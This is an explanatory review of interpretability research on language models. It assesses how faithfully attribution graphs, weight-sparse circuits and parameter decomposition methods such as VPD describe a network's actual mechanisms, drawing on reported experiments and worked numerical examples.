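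Those groups reflect the question the researchers are asking and aren't units of the network. They can include polysemantic features that fit the current prompt. One member of the "Michael Jordan" group, for example, is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Group size also varies. In the "DAG" graph, the group for saying a word with D has six features, while the one for saying a word with A has one. Inhibiting the larger group at the same strength may have a bigger effect because it changes more features. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups and labels before measuring the effects of interventions, which left less room to choose groups that fit the results they wanted.

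Researchers have since tried to make this step less subjective. *ADAG* describes each node by what contributes to it and what it contributes to, clusters nodes with similar profiles, and has a language model write the labels. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) generates four or five prompts with the same structure as the original but different contents. Comparing them should help distinguish a node that responds only to Dallas from one that responds to cities in general. Both methods make the grouping easier to repeat, but researchers still have to choose which similarities count.

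### Does the model take the substitute's path?

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses an attribution graph to argue about whether a language model understands medicine. The prompt describes a pregnant patient and asks which further symptom to check, and the path in the graph passes through features for possible diagnoses. The paper says that an attribution graph can reveal which route the model took, and adds in a footnote that the graph reconstructs the model only approximately. That caveat deserves more prominence, because the graph shows a route through the substitute model. An intervention on the original model gives better evidence about it. Inhibiting the features for the leading diagnosis changed the model's first suggestion to a symptom of the alternative diagnosis.

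Two substitutes can also show different routes through the same model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contains a path of seven Copenhagen features that activate each other in sequence. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in the first layer that write to many later layers. This makes the graph much easier to read, but the original model may really repeat the step, and it may also have Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph would not show either of these.

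Ameisen and colleagues measured in several ways how closely the substitute agreed with the original. The first figure below is for the largest transcoder on an 18-layer research model.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model, without corrections, has the same most likely next token | 50% of prompts |
| Average reconstruction error, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Average reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
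| Rank correlation between influence in the graph and effect of ablating a feature | 0.72 |
| Agreement in direction one layer after a disturbance, where 1 is perfect | about 0.8 |
| Error in the effect of that disturbance, relative to its size | about 0.4 |

The researchers measured the 50% on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude trivial cases. It would probably be higher on easy text.

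The correlation of 0.72 is encouraging because it was measured against experiments on the original model. The researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much the later features changed. But influence has no sign, so they compared only the sizes of the effects. The test can show that the graph is right about which features affect each other, but not that it is right about which excite and which inhibit.

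The last two measurements come from perturbing the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. The effects are fairly similar one layer later, but they differ more with every layer after that, especially in size, so a long path in a graph is less trustworthy than a short one. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but had slightly worse agreement in direction.

Error nodes have a similar cumulative effect. For a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", both kinds of transcoder accounted for about 80% of the inputs to the important nodes. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt with the cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with the separate transcoders. The rest began in error nodes. If errors supply a fifth of the input at each of three steps, only 51% (0.8³) of the influence leads back to the prompt, and longer paths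 lose more.

The published examples also make attribution graphs look more informative than they usually are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases their descriptions cover only a small part of the mechanism. The descriptions are incomplete partly because the researchers were looking for interesting routes. Their simplified diagrams leave out many nodes that do something obvious but necessary, such as detecting that the prompt is about arithmetic.

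An experiment on addition shows that an attribution graph can predict some of a model's behaviour but not all of it. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the final digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, with the final digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

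Studies of other kinds of model suggest that substituting transcoders gets harder as they replace more of the model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model performed close to normal when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders gave very similar results, so the large advantage that Ameisen and colleagues found for cross-layer transcoders may not apply to image models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses ordinary transcoders, with error nodes to account for the difference from the original model.

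An attribution graph can be useful even if it doesn't accurately show the model's mechanism. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the structure of attribution graphs to check a model's reasoning steps. Its hypothesis is that the underlying circuits leave "structural fingerprints" on the graphs, though it doesn't claim to observe the circuits themselves. For this method to work, the graph's structure must be reliably related to the model's errors, but each edge doesn't have to match a connection in the model.

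### Explaining where the model attends

On some prompts, frozen attention is the most serious limitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. This edge is correct but explains little, because it doesn't show why the model drew on that word instead of another.

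Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the method to answer this. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the residual stream at the current token (the query) and at the earlier one (the key). If features with activations a₁, a₂, … and vectors **u**₁, **u**₂, … make up the query, and features with activations b₁, b₂, … and vectors **v**₁, **v**₂, … make up the key, then

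score = Σ aᵢ · bⱼ · (**u**ᵢ · W**v**ⱼ) + terms for constants and errors,

where W comes from the head's weights and the sum runs over all pairs of features. Each term gives the contribution of one pair. A second calculation splits each edge between the heads that carry it, so a reader can see which scores matter.

For the Sally prompt, the heads that carry the name attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The earlier "Sally" has a feature for being an aunt's name because other heads, at that token, attend to titles such as "Aunt". The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature only where selected heads use it to compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. To get this effect, the researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they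 froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

The same method helps with multiple-choice questions. The original graph for a question about the end of the Second World War had an edge from the option letter B to the answer "B", but did not show how the model had selected 1945. The extended graph shows that the relevant heads attend to tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. This was only a hypothesis in the original paper.

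The extension describes the residual stream with sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt. It also explains the attention scores without fully explaining the attention pattern, because a token can gain attention when another token's score falls. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores for every token, but have no automatic way to find the scores that mattered for this reason.

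Other groups have looked for the relevant properties without starting from a fixed set of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that one part of the model writes and an attention head uses to determine where it attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds directions in which queries and keys match, and measures how much of each score these directions leave unexplained. That remainder plays a similar role to the error nodes.

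### Diagrams for more than one prompt

Summit, an older kind of attribution graph that Hohman, Park and colleagues introduced in 2019, summarises how an image classifier responds to a whole class of images. It finds the channels that are most often strongly active and the earlier channels that contribute most to them across the class. Its nodes are the network's own channels, so it avoids the problem of using a substitute model. But its edges summarise activity on a set of images, so a connection that is important for only a few of them can disappear from the graph.

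For language models, Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs from several prompts into one mechanism for a task. Ameisen and colleagues tried a different approach, starting from the virtual weights between transcoder features. These don't depend on the prompt, but many of the largest are interference. To reduce it, the researchers multiply each virtual weight V from source i to target j by a measure of how active the two features are together:

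adjusted weight = V × E[aᵢ · aⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where E is the average over a large body of text. The factor that multiplies V is the average activation of the source, counting most heavily the tokens on which the target is most active. Three invented sources for one target show what this does:

| Source | Virtual weight | Average activation alongside the target | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related feature | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
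| Unrelated feature, never active with the target | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature active on nearly all text | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |

The adjustment removes the unrelated feature, even though that feature has the largest virtual weight. For a real feature that promotes the names of games, the adjustment moved many unrelated connections down the list and made the top ones easier to interpret. But the third source is the strongest after the adjustment, despite its tiny virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues saw many such cases, so the adjustment does more than filter out interference.

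The method also handles inhibition badly. In y = ReLU(2a − 3b), with inputs 0 or 1, y is never active when b is 1. The average of b × y is therefore zero, and so is the adjusted weight from b to y, even if the data include a = b = 1, where the −3 keeps y off. The more reliably one feature suppresses another, the closer the adjusted weight between them is to zero.

Restricting the subject matter worked better. The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense without adjustment. For example, features that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This diagram describes addition in general instead of one sum, which makes it closer to a wiring diagram of the substitute. But it includes only connections within a single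 token, so it leaves out the attention heads that bring the two numbers together at the equals sign.

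## Can a diagram be built from the network's own parameters?

Researchers have tried two ways of drawing the network itself instead of a substitute made from transcoders. One is to train a new network with so few connections that its units and weights make a readable diagram. The other is to split an existing network's weights into pieces that add up to the originals.

### A network with few connections

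Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every update, the training program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A milder rule left about one activation in four non-zero.

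A unit in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many entries would use up scarce weights, so training discourages it. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that zeroing weights is a straightforward way to be sure a model has no interference weights. That claim depends on treating the model's own units as its features. Some of those units are polysemantic, so a weight between two of them could still combine a useful connection with a useless one.

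The models still have millions of non-zero weights, so the researchers draw the circuit for one task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations. For each task, an algorithm looks for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the loss at 0.15 nats, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. It freezes every other node at its average activation over the training text. A node is a single unit, one number inside an attention head, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes, so it has the same strength on every input, unlike an edge in an attribution graph.

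### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two numbers at the token that opens the string. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
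2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, which is the information it copies. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the detector is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the query multiplies these values by 6. The softmax then gives the opening mark e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention. If the classifier is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

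The main parts of this mechanism have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on the whole training set and found that only some have a single meaning across it.

Their circuit for closing lists is a stronger test because it predicts mistakes. A flat list ends with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. According to the diagram, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the diagram predicts that the model will mistakenly close only one bracket.

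The full model does make this mistake on long lists. An unmatched `[` in a comment above a flat list can also make the model close the list with two brackets. A diagram that correctly predicts odd behaviour on new inputs has very likely captured something real about the network.

### What sparsity costs

Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on its training text. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, zeroing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models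 to match leading ones.

To learn about dense models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's quote classifier to indicate a single quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict one. A similar experiment on predicting a colon had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, and the diagram again shows a substitute, the sparse model, rather than the dense model itself.

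### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

Pruning changes a model, so the pruned version may do a task in a different way from the full one. Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, investigated this with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks involving pronouns, but on a task about question marks only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable. However, Drori found several signs that they were unfaithful:

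- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "she" and "he".
- In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name in the sentence. In the pruned model, the head attends equally to every token, and the circuit works only because the remaining nodes are nearly inactive on everything except names.
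- Some nodes changed their meaning. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the pruned one.
- Some circuits failed on slightly different prompts. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori pruned on prompts where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found this rule, which always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts.

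Pruning can produce such circuits through normalisation. Removing most nodes makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation step amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes with a weak effect can then determine the answer. When Drori froze the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes. Freezing made them generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it isn't a complete solution.

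Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 more nodes. A commenter, apparently from the original team, was surprised that zero gave smaller circuits, because averages had generally given smaller ones in their own experiments. The commenter also found the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

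Drori says that his results count against the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on sparse training itself. They also don't refute the circuits for strings and lists, which the original team examined by hand and tested on new inputs. But the 16-fold difference in size comes from comparing circuits that pruning found. Drori suggests checking whether the difference remains with a more faithful pruning method, which seems necessary before anyone relies on the figure.

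### Removing pieces in any combination

Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, suggested a general explanation. If an algorithm can choose many nodes to remove from a large network, it can choose a set whose effects cancel so that the remaining network gives the right answer. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the unneeded nodes to remove, and trusting the circuit only if it still gives the right answer.

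Redundant pieces show why this is a stricter test. Suppose that a network has a single weight of 1 from x to y, so y = x. Someone splits this weight into A = 1, B = 1 and C = −1, and claims that the network uses A on sentences about cats and B on sentences about dogs. A and B are copies of the same connection, and C is there only to make the total right. For a sentence about cats with x = 1, the claim is that only A matters:

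| Pieces left in | Total weight | y |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (the original network) | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |

B and C cancel each other out, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. They therefore seem unnecessary, and the false claim passes. Removing either one alone changes the output, so testing every combination shows that the claim is false.

This stricter test also handles overdetermination, where either of two pieces is enough to produce the output. In that case, at least one of them has to count as needed.

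### Splitting a network's weights

In May 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere published a method that includes this test in its training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls it adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It leaves the network's architecture alone and writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = **d**₁**e**₁ᵀ + **d**₂**e**₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

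Each product **de**ᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations **x** point along **e** and adds that amount of **d** to the output, so its contribution is (**e** · **x**)**d**. Unlike a transcoder feature, a rank-one piece has no threshold of its own, and the network's non-linear steps stay in place. There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

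The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces don't capture. It serves a similar purpose to the error nodes in an attribution graph, but it is a fixed matrix instead of a correction for each prompt. Training is designed to keep it small.

A second neural network reads the model's activations and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece at each token. The method then multiplies each piece by

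m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the piece stays in full. If g is 0, then m can take any value, so the method can remove the piece completely, partly or not at all. The remainder always has an importance of 0. The model should make nearly the same predictions for every choice of r.

Training can't try every value of r, so it uses some random values and some chosen adversarially, by gradient ascent, to do as much damage as possible. It also penalises importance, so that as few pieces as possible count as needed at each token. A further penalty is higher for one piece needed half the time than for two pieces each needed a quarter of the time. This favours splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs.

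Two earlier methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and then stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), had introduced most of these ideas, though mainly on toy models. SPD used only random values of r. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares it to the game of Jenga, in which players remove blocks without toppling the tower. For language models, random removal was too weak a test, because an adversary could find removals that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

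With an unrestricted adversary, however, even a good decomposition could fail the test because of interference. Suppose that 100 unneeded pieces each add 0.1 or −0.1 to some quantity. These contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1 in either direction. If half are negative and the adversary removes only those, the total becomes 5. VPD therefore makes the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit the noise on one input. The researchers don't yet know how much robustness to require.

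### How closely do the pieces match the model?

The researchers applied VPD to a language model with four layers and about 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, which contain all of its roughly 28 million parameters apart from the word vectors. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 counted as needed at each token. The table below shows how well the model predicts text without the remainder. The last column gives how much of its original training the model would need to do equally well:

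| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last stages of training improve the loss only slightly, so even this small gap in loss means that a diagram of the needed pieces describes a noticeably worse model.

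The adversarial test shows a bigger gap. KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions, measures the difference between the original and altered predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging removal. After 160 steps it was 25, which is worse than guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens. So removing some combinations of the unneeded pieces still does serious damage, although a short search finds only moderate damage.

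The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less under all three ways of counting the parts. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to imitate individual layers, which favours VPD in this test. When they trained both on the same objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, but it was more robust when the test differed from its training objective.

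VPD has a clearer advantage in avoiding the overly specific features that larger transcoders tend to have. It used about the same number of pieces when the number available ranged from half to four times the usual number. This fits the example of A, B and C, because copies for different inputs fail the test of removing any combination.

### Attention spread over several heads

Diagrams of attention usually treat each head as a unit, but a model can spread one computation over several heads. In the second layer of this model, one head mostly attends to the previous token, and several others do so less strongly. VPD yields one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix that together account for much of this behaviour across the heads. Both are needed at nearly every token. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had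 little effect.

Other pairs are more selective. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and a matching key piece responds to "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is", mainly through two heads. They can also make a verb late in a text attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, an error one could predict from their vectors.

### Six pieces or 150?

Attribution graphs can use these pieces as nodes. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the pieces needed for this prediction, with and without an adversary:

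| Search method | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | With the most damaging removal found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two short paths that are easy to understand. One carries information about being female from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. Removing the last piece of that path from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

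But if the adversary can choose which of the other pieces to leave in, "her" almost disappears from the model's predictions. The six pieces are enough to promote "her", but not to suppress the parts of the model that promote other words. Someone who saw only the small graph would think the rest of the model was irrelevant.

The larger graph is better but still incomplete. The full model is only moderately confident in "her", but the graph's pieces alone make it virtually certain, because the search rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of closeness to the model's own probability. The graph is also too large for the researchers to have fully explained it. For "The prince lost his crown", the corresponding graph has 160 pieces, and 95 of the 150 pieces from the princess graph appear in it at the same positions.

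The nodes in these graphs are parts of the model, but the edges are still gradient attributions for one prompt. The graph alone also isn't enough to calculate the model's output, because an edge shows the size of an influence but not how several influences combine at a non-linear step.

The commenter who proposed using an adversary also suspected, but had not checked, that recent circuits made from a model's plain units have the same problem as the small graph. An adversary would be worth trying on the roughly 200 units that Arora and colleagues found nearly sufficient for choosing a verb form.

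### Editing the model from its diagram

If a diagram shows what a piece responds to and what it adds, we should be able to predict the effect of editing that piece. The researchers tested this on emoticons such as :) and ;). In the third layer, they found several pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the **e** of one piece and replaced its **d** with a vector that promotes the letter "o". The model should then turn emoticons into surprised faces, like :o, and still use colons normally in other text.

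The edit mostly worked as intended, with some side effects. LoRA, a common method that trains a small change to a weight matrix from examples, struck a better balance than the manual edit between predicting "o" and leaving other predictions alone when it had 947 examples. With 10 examples, it did better than the manual edit on the text around emoticons but worse on text in general.

This is good evidence that the piece's **e** picks out emoticons and that changing its **d** has the expected effect. It provides little evidence about longer paths in a diagram, because the edit involved a single piece close to the output. The researchers also deliberately chose a task for which the model had a few specialised pieces. But the comparison makes VPD look worse than it is, because the researchers used the chosen piece to find the examples for LoRA.

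### What still depends on the inputs

The pieces of a decomposition are weights, but the training data determine how VPD divides them. In the earlier network y = ReLU(2a − 3b), the −3 never affects the output on the data, so a piece containing only this connection would have an importance of 0 on every example. The −3 would still be somewhere in the pieces or the remainder, but a diagram of the needed pieces would leave it out. Pruned circuits in weight-sparse models have a similar limitation, because the pruning algorithm chooses their nodes using examples of one task.

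VPD also needs variation in when the model uses its parts. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader pointed out that VPD seems to rely on each piece mattering for only a small share of tokens. A defender of the method replied that it had found the previous-token pieces, which are needed almost everywhere. But the defender conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token, or if two circuits were always needed at the same time.

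The method's announcement describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for "models people care about". That seems optimistic, because the tested model is tiny by current standards and its decomposition fails under a longer adversarial search.

The labels on the pieces also come from data. A language model writes them after seeing text on which each piece is needed, so they can be wrong in the same ways as labels for units. Two query pieces in the second layer respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text, but their automatic labels do not reflect this. One piece on the path from "princess" to "her" is needed for female names and other text about women, but also for some scientific writing. Labeling it "female" is reasonable on this prompt but would be misleading in a diagram of the whole model.
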